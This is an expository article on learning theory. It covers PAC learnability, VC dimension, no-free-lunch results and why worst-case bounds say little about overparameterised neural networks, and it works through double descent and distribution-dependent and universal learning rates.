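# PAC learnability and notions of learnability specific to the data and the algorithm

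## What does it mean for something to be PAC learnable?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical definition of what it takes to learn a rule from examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed it in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), and it became the usual starting point of computational learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learning problem needs. Given a large enough random sample, a PAC learning algorithm will probably (with a chance as close to certainty as one likes) produce a rule that is approximately correct (with an error rate as low as one likes).

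PAC learnability is a property of a whole set of candidate rules, and its guarantee must hold however the data are distributed. This strict requirement makes clean theorems possible, but it also makes the theory of little use for large neural networks. Theorists therefore looked for finer definitions, tied to particular data or to a particular training method. These definitions reuse most of the original vocabulary.

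### A small task and its vocabulary

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues illustrated learning with the concept of "medium build". They took a man to be of medium build if he weighed between 150 and 185 pounds and was between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. Suppose a program does not know these limits. It receives the weights and heights of some men, each labelled as medium build or not, and must output a rule for labelling other men.

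The theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution D. Statisticians call such a sample independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The program does not know D, which could describe a population of jockeys or of basketball players, but the men it will later have to label also come from D. Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that this rules out distributional shift, so a kind of man who is rare in training is equally rare afterwards. The theory does not cover a rule learned on jockeys and used on basketball players.

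A predictor is any function from inputs to labels. Its **risk** is the probability that it mislabels a new man drawn from D. Its **empirical risk** is the fraction of the training sample that it mislabels. The program can compute empirical risk but not risk, because risk depends on D. The **generalisation gap** is the difference between the trained predictor's risk and its empirical risk.

If a learner may choose any function that does well on the sample, its choice can do badly on new data. Suppose 40 per cent of the population is of medium build, and a program memorises its sample and answers "no" for every weight and height not in it. If the measurements are fine enough that no two men match exactly, this program has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of 40 per cent. The learner therefore needs a **hypothesis class**, H, a set of functions chosen before the data arrive, from which the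 predictor must come. For medium build, the natural class is the set of all rectangles in the weight-height plane with sides parallel to the axes. **Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) means choosing a function in H with the lowest error on the sample. Several rectangles will usually tie for the lowest error, and ERM does not specify which to choose.

### The definition

In the modern textbook definition, a class H is PAC learnable if some learning algorithm A and some function m(ε, δ) satisfy the following condition. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every distribution D on which some function in H has zero risk, if A receives at least m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a predictor with risk at most ε.

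The definition fixes one learner and one sample size first, then requires them to work for every distribution. Suppose a theorist names an algorithm and claims that 500 men are enough for 5 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. An opponent then chooses the population and the true rectangle, and the theorist may not ask for more men. Blumer and colleagues explicitly required that the bounds on the sample size "must be independent of the underlying distribution". Letting the sample size vary with D gives a weaker notion, as does requiring success on only a single D, which Blumer and colleagues also defined. Skalse notes that some classes are learnable when D is uniform but not in general, though he thinks the single-distribution version "ends up not being very insightful".

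A distribution is *realisable* if some function in H makes no errors on it. Realisability is a strong assumption about real data. Two men of the same weight and height may get different labels from different doctors, and then no rectangle labels both correctly. The *agnostic* version of the definition drops the assumption and requires only that, on every distribution, the learner's risk come within ε of the lowest risk that any function in H achieves. An agnostic learner can therefore satisfy this definition with a predictor that is wrong a third of the time, provided that the best rectangle does hardly better.

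Valiant's own definition differed from the modern one. It concerned classes of programs for Boolean concepts, and it required the learning algorithm to run in polynomial time. A single parameter h limited both the error and the probability of failure to 1/h. The learner drew only positive examples at random, but it could also query an oracle on inputs it chose, and the program it produced could never wrongly answer "yes". Running time mattered to Valiant because, if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn. Much of the later work, like the modern definition, ignores running time and counts only examples.

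### Counting examples

Blumer and colleagues gave a learner for rectangles that is simple enough to check by hand. It outputs the smallest rectangle containing every man with a "yes" label. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its only errors are men of medium build who fall in the margin between the two. Now lay four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to hold probability ε/4. (If the whole rectangle holds less than ε, there is nothing to prove.) Once the sample includes a man from each strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and the margin holds at most ε. A single draw misses a given strip with probability at most 1 − ε/4, so m draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm/4). The chance of missing at least one of the four strips is at most four times that. Setting this equal to δ gives

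m = (4/ε) ln(4/δ),

or 480 men for an error of 5 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent. Nothing about the population enters the calculation, because the strips have their widths in probability and not in pounds or inches. Where men are plentiful the strips are thin, and where men are scarce they are wide.

A similar argument covers any finite class, whatever its shape. Suppose the program may place its limits only at 45 or so marks on each scale. That makes about a thousand weight ranges and a thousand height ranges, hence about a million rectangles, and suppose the true rule is one of them. Take some rectangle whose risk exceeds ε. It labels one random man correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m men correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities),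 the chance that *any* such bad rectangle survives the whole sample is at most |H| e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of functions in the class. This is no more than δ as soon as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million functions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.82 + 4.61)/0.05 = 368.4, so 369 examples are enough. With 99 per cent confidence, any rectangle in the class that fits 369 random men perfectly has a risk of at most 5 per cent. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so 645 examples are enough for a trillion functions.

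The sufficient sample size is much larger without realisability. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, course notes by Sutherland (2025), gives (2/ε²) ln((|H| + 1)/δ) for ERM in the agnostic case, which comes to 14,737 with the same numbers. The increase is due to the square on ε. Distinguishing an error rate of 30 per cent from one of 35 per cent takes many more trials than detecting an error in a rule that is supposed to make none.

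### VC dimension and uniform convergence

The finite-class formula gives no useful bound when H is infinite, yet a sample of 480 men was enough for the infinite class of all rectangles. The number of functions in a class is evidently too crude a measure of how much data it needs. A better measure is how many different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of inputs.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for each possible way of labelling them, some function in the class produces exactly that labelling. For example, rectangles shatter a set of four men who form a diamond in the weight-height plane, where one is the lightest, another the heaviest, another the shortest and another the tallest. There are 16 ways to label these men, and some rectangle produces each one. Rectangles cannot shatter any set of five men. A lightest, a heaviest, a shortest and a tallest man make up at most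 four of the five, so at least one man is left over. Any rectangle that contains the men at the extremes also contains the leftover man, so no rectangle labels him "no" and the others "yes".

The **VC dimension** of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane and 3 for straight-line boundaries. If the class shatters sets of every size, the dimension is infinite, as it is for convex polygons with any number of sides. A class of a million functions has a dimension of at most 19, because shattering 20 inputs takes at least 2^20 = 1,048,576 functions. The number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, the rules that answer "yes" where sin(θx) is positive have only one parameter, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite.

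A finite VC dimension guarantees **uniform convergence**: with high probability over a large enough sample, the empirical risk of every function in H is simultaneously close to its risk. The sample size needed does not depend on D. The guarantee has to cover all the functions at once because a learner picks its rectangle after seeing the sample, and picks one that looks good on that sample. For one rectangle fixed in advance, the law of large numbers would be enough.

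Uniform convergence is enough for ERM to learn the class. Suppose every function's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its risk. Then the function ERM chooses has risk at most its empirical risk plus ε/2. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best function in the class, which is at most the best function's risk plus ε/2. The chosen function's risk is therefore at most ε above the best function's risk.

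The fundamental theorem of statistical learning ties these ideas together. For binary classification, with risk as the probability of a wrong label, the following statements are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has the uniform convergence property.
- H is PAC learnable, in the realisable or the agnostic sense.
- Every ERM rule is a PAC learner for H, again in either sense.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) credits the central result, on uniform convergence, to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. Blumer and colleagues connected it with Valiant's notion of learning. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) proves from the standard axioms of set theory that without some measurability assumption on the class, a learner that always fits its sample can fail to be PAC even when the VC dimension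 is one.

The theorem implies that a class is either learnable from a number of examples roughly proportional to its VC dimension or not PAC learnable at all. It also implies that if any learner succeeds, then every ERM rule succeeds, however it breaks ties. This is because, as Skalse explains, a learner gains nothing in the worst case by preferring some well-fitting functions to others when an adversary may choose both the true function and the distribution.

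A general bound calls for more examples than an argument tailored to one class. Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner that picks any rule fitting its sample from a class of VC dimension d needs at most the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples. For rectangles, at the same accuracy and confidence as before, the bound is 5,135 men, more than ten times as many as the argument specific to rectangles required. Large neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension too, but it is so large that the bound calls for far more data than they need in practice.

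### No free lunch

By the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner can do without a restricted class, however clever it is. The basic argument relies on counting. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through it for inputs with three yes-or-no features. In the build example, if the records show only whether a man is heavy, whether he is tall and whether he is over forty, there are eight kinds of man and 2^8 = 256 possible ways to label them.

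Suppose the sample covers six of the eight kinds. Four labellings are consistent with it, one for each way of labelling the remaining two kinds. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it is right about both under one labelling, wrong about both under another, and right about only one under each of the other two. Its error on the unseen kinds, averaged over the four labellings, is therefore one half, whether it extrapolates sensibly or does the opposite.

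PAC theory has its own version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which explains why infinite VC dimension rules out learnability. For any learner and any sample size m of at most half the VC dimension of H, there is a realisable distribution on which the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Sutherland's proof starts with 2m equally likely inputs that H shatters and labels them by fair coin tosses. A sample of size m contains at most half of these inputs, so a new input is unseen with probability at least 1/2, and the learner mislabels an unseen input with probability 1/2. Its risk, averaged over samples and coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/4. At least one labelling must then give an average risk of at least 1/4 over samples, and some function in H produces that labelling because H shatters the inputs. Markov's inequality converts this average into the stated probability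 bound.

Sutherland notes that the hard distribution depends on both the learner and the sample size m, so there need not be a single distribution on which the learner keeps failing as m grows. This leaves room for guarantees whose rates depend on the distribution.

The no-free-lunch theorem certainly implies that every learner, taken as a fixed map from samples to predictors, has an **inductive bias**. It favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, and in some situations that preference is wrong. David Wolpert, who proved the early versions of the theorem in the 1990s, drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because the average gives equal weight to every conceivable labelling, which they argue amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible.

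The theorems also do not rule out general guarantees. ERM takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and the fundamental theorem gives a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification, and it is enough to show why minimising training error is a better policy than maximising it. It does not explain where a good class comes from, which is the question Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) raise in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue that experience with earlier tasks cannot be the whole answer, because the same counting applies to a sequence of tasks, and the tasks seen so far are compatible with every possible next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are content with a guarantee conditional on the class, while Ebtekar and colleagues also want grounds for choosing the class, but they do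 not really disagree about the theorems.

### A small gap is not a low risk

Uniform convergence controls the generalisation gap, but a predictor with a small gap can still be very poor. For example, the class whose only member is the rule "no man is of medium build" has VC dimension zero. The rule's risk is 40 per cent, and its empirical risk on a few hundred men will be close to that, so the gap is negligible.

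Theorists therefore split the risk of a trained predictor into two parts. The *approximation error* is the lowest risk that any function in H achieves. The *estimation error* is the extra risk from choosing a function worse than the best in H. A richer class can only lower the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error, so choosing a class involves a trade-off. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that uniform convergence bounds the estimation error, whereas a low approximation error depends on how well the class suits the task, which theorists analyze only informally.

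A class with a low VC dimension need not be simple or sensible, as an observation by Sutherland shows. Suppose we colour the weight-height plane black and white in any fixed pattern and reverse every rectangle's answers on the black parts. The resulting class still has VC dimension 4 and the same guarantee for the same number of examples, but if the pattern is complicated enough, no function in the class recognises medium build well.

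## Why does the PAC guarantee say so little about large neural networks?

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) is fixed before training, and training adjusts the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. The hypothesis class is therefore the set of all functions that the architecture can compute with some setting of its parameters. The PAC guarantee is useful only if the VC dimension of this class is small compared with the number of training examples.

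### More parameters than examples

A short construction shows that VC dimension can grow in proportion to the size of a network. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line, where they land at points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold b and outputs the amount by which a point exceeds it, or zero if the point is below it. We set the thresholds so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second only the first two, and so on. We can therefore choose the n output weights one at a time, each fitting one more label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. The network shatters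 the n inputs, so its VC dimension is at least n.

Depth raises the VC dimension further. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times WL log W. They also built networks that reach a constant times WL log(W/L). Other architectures of the same size may have a smaller VC dimension.

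Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per image. It is heavily **overparameterised**, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples and many parameter settings fit the sample perfectly. The one-hidden-layer construction needs only 102,352 weights to fit any labelling of these images.

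Suppose that the task had two classes and that the VC dimension only equalled the number of parameters. The general bound of Blumer and colleagues would then require about 2.1 billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent, more than 40,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. For 50,000 examples the bound is **vacuous**, meaning that it is true but no lower than the error rate of guessing.

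### The random-label experiments

A vacuous bound might only mean that the network never uses most of its capacity. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the same architectures, with the same training settings, on the original data and on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that batch.

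On CIFAR-10 they compared the small Inception with a small Alexnet, another network that applies the same filters across the whole image, and with plain fully connected networks. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
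|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, about the same as guessing. Networks also fitted random labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise.

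The small Inception has a generalisation gap of 14 points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones. Its VC dimension is the same in both cases because VC dimension depends only on the architecture. Any bound on the gap that holds for every labelling must therefore be at least 90 points, even when the labels are real. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the inputs in the sample. It does not help either, since these networks fit such labels almost perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats the result as evidence that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that networks cannot generalise.

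Regularisers do not explain the results in the table, because those networks were trained without them. Regularisers are changes to training meant to discourage overfitting, such as weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero), dropout (which switches off random units during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). Adding random cropping and weight decay raised the small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, whereas changing the architecture made a difference of about 35 points.

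Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all three lowered test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 fitted 91.18 per cent of the random ImageNet labels even with dropout and weight decay, although weight decay did stop the small Alexnet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

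### Could training reach only a small class?

SGD starts from one setting of the parameters and takes a limited number of steps, so it does not search the whole hypothesis class. The functions it can reach may form a much smaller class with a low VC dimension, in which case the classical theory would explain the good results.

The random labels also rule out the possibility that SGD can reach only a small class of functions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, such a class would have a small generalisation gap. With random labels the risk is at the level of guessing, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero. The same conclusion follows from counting the 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes. If SGD could reach only K functions, they would match at most K of these labellings, and a random labelling would be among them with probability at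 most K/10^50,000. Since SGD did fit a random labelling, K is almost certainly enormous.

The functions that SGD learns from *true* labels may still form a small set. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) offers some evidence from experiments with three types of network, in which the inner layers' weight matrices had low rank (roughly, they used few independent directions) after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. But this set depends on both the data and the training algorithm, whereas PAC theory requires a class chosen before the data arrive.

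### Noisy labels and the generalisation gap

Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that the random-label experiments do not rule out a bound that depends on the training labels. Such a bound could be large for random labels and small for true ones. This could work when the true labels contain almost no noise, but it fails for a predictor that fits noisy labels perfectly.

Suppose a clerk records the wrong build for 10 per cent of men, both in the training sample and afterwards. Even a predictor that used the true rectangle would disagree with 10 per cent of the new labels, so no predictor can have a risk below 10 per cent. A predictor that **interpolates** fits the training data perfectly, including the clerk's mistakes, so its empirical risk is zero and its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points. In general, if a fraction q of the labels is noise of this kind, every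 interpolating predictor has a gap of at least q, so no correct bound on its gap can fall below q, however large the sample.

This does not contradict uniform convergence. In a class of finite VC dimension, the gap must fall below q for every function once the sample is large enough, and then no function in the class can interpolate the noisy sample. The argument matters when the network grows with the data, or when the class is rich enough to fit samples of any size.

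Kernel machines are one such class. They predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, and a common type can interpolate any labels on distinct inputs. Belkin describes experiments in which random labels replaced up to 80 per cent of the originals. At that level in a two-class problem, half of the replacements are right by chance, so the lowest possible risk is 40 per cent if the original labels are free of noise, while guessing gives 50 per cent. The interpolating kernel machines came close to the lowest possible risk. A bound on the gap that explained this would have to lie between 40 and 50 per cent, but the constants and logarithmic factors in typical bounds make such precision impossible. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) found that existing bounds for these machines diverge as noisy data accumulate. Since kernel machines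 have no deep layers, depth is unlikely to be the main cause.

A guarantee on risk can still exist without a useful guarantee on the gap. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new man the label of the most similar man in the sample. It interpolates, but Belkin cites a classical result showing that its risk is at most twice the lowest possible risk in the limit of unlimited data. In the clerk example, the new label and the neighbour's label disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent.

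### Double descent

Textbooks traditionally drew test error as a U-shaped curve against the size of the class, because of the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the point where the model first fits its sample perfectly. They found that error could fall again, a pattern they called **double descent**.

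One experiment used 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network whose first layer had fixed random weights, so training adjusted only the weights on the features that layer produced. As features were added, test error followed the U-shaped curve and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit the sample perfectly and could not classify new digits. With more features the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Beyond the peak, infinitely many choices of weights fit the sample perfectly, and each added feature allows more of them. The training procedure picked the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

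A fully trained network with one hidden layer produced a similar curve on 4,000 images. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters (the number of images times the ten outputs), or only about 50 hidden units.

The peak does not always appear. In the experiments in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), test error typically fell steadily as networks grew, and a peak appeared when the experimenters added label noise. The pattern was not entirely new, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989.

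In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) objected to how these plots count complexity. In the random-feature experiment, each feature up to the 10,000th adds another weight that the data determine. After that, the number of independently determined weights stays at 10,000, and further features only improve the set of directions on which the model fits those weights. Curth and colleagues varied the number of fitted directions and the number of surplus features separately. The error followed the usual U as they added fitted directions and only fell as they added surplus features. They could move the peak, or create several, by changing when they switched from adding one to adding the other. The published curves for decision trees had a similar switch, from growing one tree to averaging many.

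Curth and colleagues then proposed a single measure of complexity, the *effective number of parameters*, for any method whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. It is the sum of the squared weights for each new input, averaged over the new inputs and multiplied by the sample size n. If a method averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, each of those labels has weight 1/k, the squares add up to 1/k, and the effective number is n/k. Averaging over more labels therefore counts as lower complexity. When they plotted test error against this number, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

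Their study covered trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression, and explicitly left out deep learning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extended the measure to neural networks by approximating training as a sum of small linear steps. For networks with one hidden layer trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the effective number on test images fell beyond the peak, while the number on training images kept rising. This supports the objection for small networks, but it does not restore the PAC guarantee, because the effective number describes a trained predictor on particular inputs. It cannot replace VC dimension, which is a property of a class fixed in advance.

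Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces many textbook intuitions to problems in which the inputs stay the same and only the noisy labels change. If the clerk records the same men again, an interpolating predictor with any number of parameters repeats the old labels, 18 per cent of which differ from the new ones, so a second descent in error is possible only on new inputs.

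### The theory is inapplicable, not false

These findings are consistent with the theorems of PAC learning. For a ReLU network of fixed size, the guarantee would take effect with enough data, but CIFAR-10 has far too few images. If a class can interpolate samples of every size, its VC dimension is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a distribution-free guarantee of success requires a class of finite capacity, but success itself does not.

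The PAC guarantee is so conservative because it must hold for every distribution, including the hard ones in the no-free-lunch theorem. If each CIFAR-10 image had one fixed random label, a network could memorise the training images and still learn nothing about the others. With the true labels, the same network classifies most new images correctly. A distribution-free guarantee has to cover both cases with a single sample size.

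Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, describes a similar mismatch in linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method takes exponential time. Yet the simplex method routinely solves practical problems with millions of variables, and it outperforms the ellipsoid method, which has a much better worst-case guarantee. The Klee–Minty result is correct, but it is a poor guide to performance on practical problems. Roughgarden regards overparameterised networks as a similar case, and thinks their success probably depends on special properties of real data and of SGD.

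## What changes if the guarantee may depend on the data distribution?

A PAC guarantee requires one sample size that is large enough for every distribution. Theorists have relaxed this requirement by telling the learner the distribution, letting the constants in the guarantee vary with the distribution, or computing the guarantee from the sample. Each change makes some classes of infinite VC dimension learnable.

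### Learning under one known distribution

Suppose a man counts as tall if his height exceeds some limit, and the learner knows the distribution of men's heights but not the limit. Before seeing any labels, the learner can list 20 candidate rules, with limits at the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th, and so on up to the 97.5th. The true limit lies within 2.5 percentile points of one of these, so that rule mislabels at most 2.5 per cent of men.

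The distance between two rules is the probability, under D, that they give different answers. An *ε-cover* of a class is a set of rules such that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them. The **covering number** N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. Benedek and Itai proved in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991) that a class is learnable under a known D exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. Learnability here still requires one learner and one sample size to work for every function in the class.

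Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, gives sample-size bounds for an earlier version of this theorem. The learner takes a smallest ε/2-cover and outputs the rule in it with the fewest errors on the sample. Any sample larger than (32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ) is enough. No learner can succeed with fewer than log₂((1 − δ)N(2ε)) examples, because m yes-or-no labels allow at most 2^m different outputs.

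For the height rule, with an error of 5 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, the bound that uses the distribution gives a sufficient sample of 4,865 men. The distribution-free bound of Blumer and colleagues gives 1,284, since the class has VC dimension 1. Knowing the distribution therefore does not improve the bound here, but it helps with classes that are not PAC learnable.

Kulkarni gives an example in which the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One function in the class outputs "yes" everywhere, and each of the others outputs "yes" only on a finite set of points. The finite sets shatter any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite. But a finite set has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so two functions, "always yes" and "always no", cover the whole class at every ε. With probability 1, the learner can identify which of the two is right from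 a single labelled example.

ERM can still fail on this class. If the true label is always "yes", a finite set containing every sampled point fits the sample perfectly but has a risk of 1, however large the sample. The equivalences of the fundamental theorem therefore no longer hold once the distribution is fixed. A class can be learnable without uniform convergence, and some ERM rules can fail where another learner succeeds.

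Some classes still cannot be learned. Consider the sets of numbers in [0, 1] whose first binary digit is 1, whose second is 1, and so on. Any two of these sets disagree on half the interval, so no rule lies within 1/5 of more than one of them, and a class that contains them all has no finite cover at that distance. Kulkarni also showed that if the VC dimension is finite, a single bound on the covering number N(ε) holds for every distribution, and if it is infinite, the covering numbers grow without limit along some sequence of distributions.

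The learner is hard to use in practice because it must know D to build its cover. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, for example, though a statistician may know the distribution of heights.

### Universal learning

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, leave the distribution unknown but let the constants in the guarantee depend on it. They judge a learner by its learning curve, its expected risk as a function of the sample size n. A class is *universally learnable at rate R* if there is a learner such that, for every realisable distribution D, the expected risk is at most C·R(cn) at every n, where the positive constants C and c may depend on D. A distribution counts as realisable here if functions in the class achieve arbitrarily small risk. The PAC version requires the same C and c to work for every realisable D.

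The rate can depend on whether the distribution is fixed before or after the sample size. Suppose that one man in k has an unusual build, and that the learner mislabels such men until its sample includes one. Its expected risk after n examples is (1/k)(1 − 1/k)^n, or roughly (1/k)e^(−n/k), which falls exponentially for any fixed k. But if an opponent may choose k after learning n, he picks a k close to n, and the risk is about 1/(en). The worst case over all k therefore falls only in proportion to 1/n. Bousquet and colleagues argue that practitioners observe the curve for a single distribution rather than this worst case, because they train on larger and larger samples from one source.

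Their main theorem is a trichotomy. For every class of at least three functions, the best universal rate is exactly one of the following:

- exponential, e^(−n);
- linear, which in this literature means 1/n;
- arbitrarily slow.

In the arbitrarily slow case, there is a learner whose risk still goes to zero on every realisable distribution. But for any learner and any proposed rate, there is a distribution on which the learner's risk is at or above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. PAC theory has only two cases, a rate of 1/n or no learning.

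Finite classes have exponential rates. Let ε be the lowest non-zero risk among the functions in a finite class H. The probability that some function with non-zero risk fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n, by the same union bound as before. Here ε is a property of the distribution rather than a target the user chose.

Height limits on the real line can be learned at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. A sample leaves a gap between the tallest man labelled "no" and the shortest labelled "yes". The learner cannot tell from the sample where in this gap the limit lies, so it may mislabel men whose heights fall there. Under a smooth distribution of heights, the probability of a height in the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

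The class of all measurable functions (in effect, all functions that probability theory can handle) requires arbitrarily slow rates. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some methods, including certain nearest-neighbour averages, approach the lowest possible risk on every distribution as the sample grows, but no learner has a bound, valid for every distribution, on how much data it needs to get close to that risk.

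### The trees that decide the rate

The boundary between exponential and linear rates depends on a game. In each round, an adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the true label. The adversary may choose the labels during the game, provided that after each round some function in the class agrees with all the labels announced so far.

A *Littlestone tree* is a plan for the adversary. It has an input at each node and one branch for each label, and the labels along every finite path agree with some function in the class. If the tree is infinite, the adversary can contradict the learner in every round. For limits on the real line, the adversary names a height, declares the prediction wrong, and then names another height within the range where the limit could still lie. This can continue forever because that range always contains another height.

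If heights come in whole inches, the adversary's plan fails. Once he has said "yes" at 70 inches, the limit must be one of finitely many whole numbers, and he soon runs out. He can delay this as long as he likes by first saying "no" to greater and greater heights, so there are Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one. Limits on the whole numbers are therefore learnable at an exponential rate. In general, when a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some strategy makes only finitely many mistakes against any adversary. Bousquet and colleagues get the exponential rate by running this strategy on separate batches of the sample and combining the resulting predictors.

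The boundary between linear and arbitrarily slow rates depends on whether there is an infinite *VCL tree* (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone). The root of a VCL tree holds one input, each node in the next layer holds two, each node in the layer after that holds three, and so on. Every node has a branch for each possible labelling of its inputs, so a path down an infinite tree passes through larger and larger shattered sets. Without an infinite tree, a learner eventually finds some k such that, for any k inputs, it can rule out at least one labelling. From then on it can treat the problem much like one with VC dimension k − 1, which gives the linear rate.

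| Infinite Littlestone tree? | Infinite VCL tree? | Best universal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | e^(−n) |
| Yes | No | 1/n |
| Yes | Yes | Arbitrarily slow |

### Fast learning without PAC learnability

Bousquet and colleagues give an example of a class that is not PAC learnable but has an exponential universal rate. Its domain can be pictured as the residents of infinitely many villages, where village k has k residents. Each function in the class labels some residents of a single village (possibly none) "yes" and everyone else "no". The class shatters every village, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the first "yes" in the sample identifies the village and leaves only finitely many possible functions, so the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.

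A simple learner achieves the exponential rate by answering "yes" only for residents it has seen with that label. It errs only on "yes" residents it has not seen. There are at most k of these, and the chance of missing any given one falls exponentially with the number of examples. An exponential rate can still be slow. If the population is one village of 1,000 equally likely residents, all labelled "yes", the expected risk is 90 per cent after 100 examples, and reaching 1 per cent takes about 4,600. An opponent who knows the sample size can always choose a larger village, so no PAC guarantee exists.

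This learner is an ERM rule, since its output belongs to the class and fits the sample perfectly. Other ERM rules do far worse. Suppose that every label is "no" and that 10 per cent of the probability is spread evenly over a village of a million residents. After a million draws, at least 900,000 or so of the residents are still unseen. A rule that answers "yes" for all of them also fits the sample perfectly, but its risk is about 9 per cent. With a sequence of ever larger villages, such a rule can learn arbitrarily slowly. The choice among perfect fits therefore determines how fast the learner improves, whereas in PAC theory either all ERM rules learn a class or none do.

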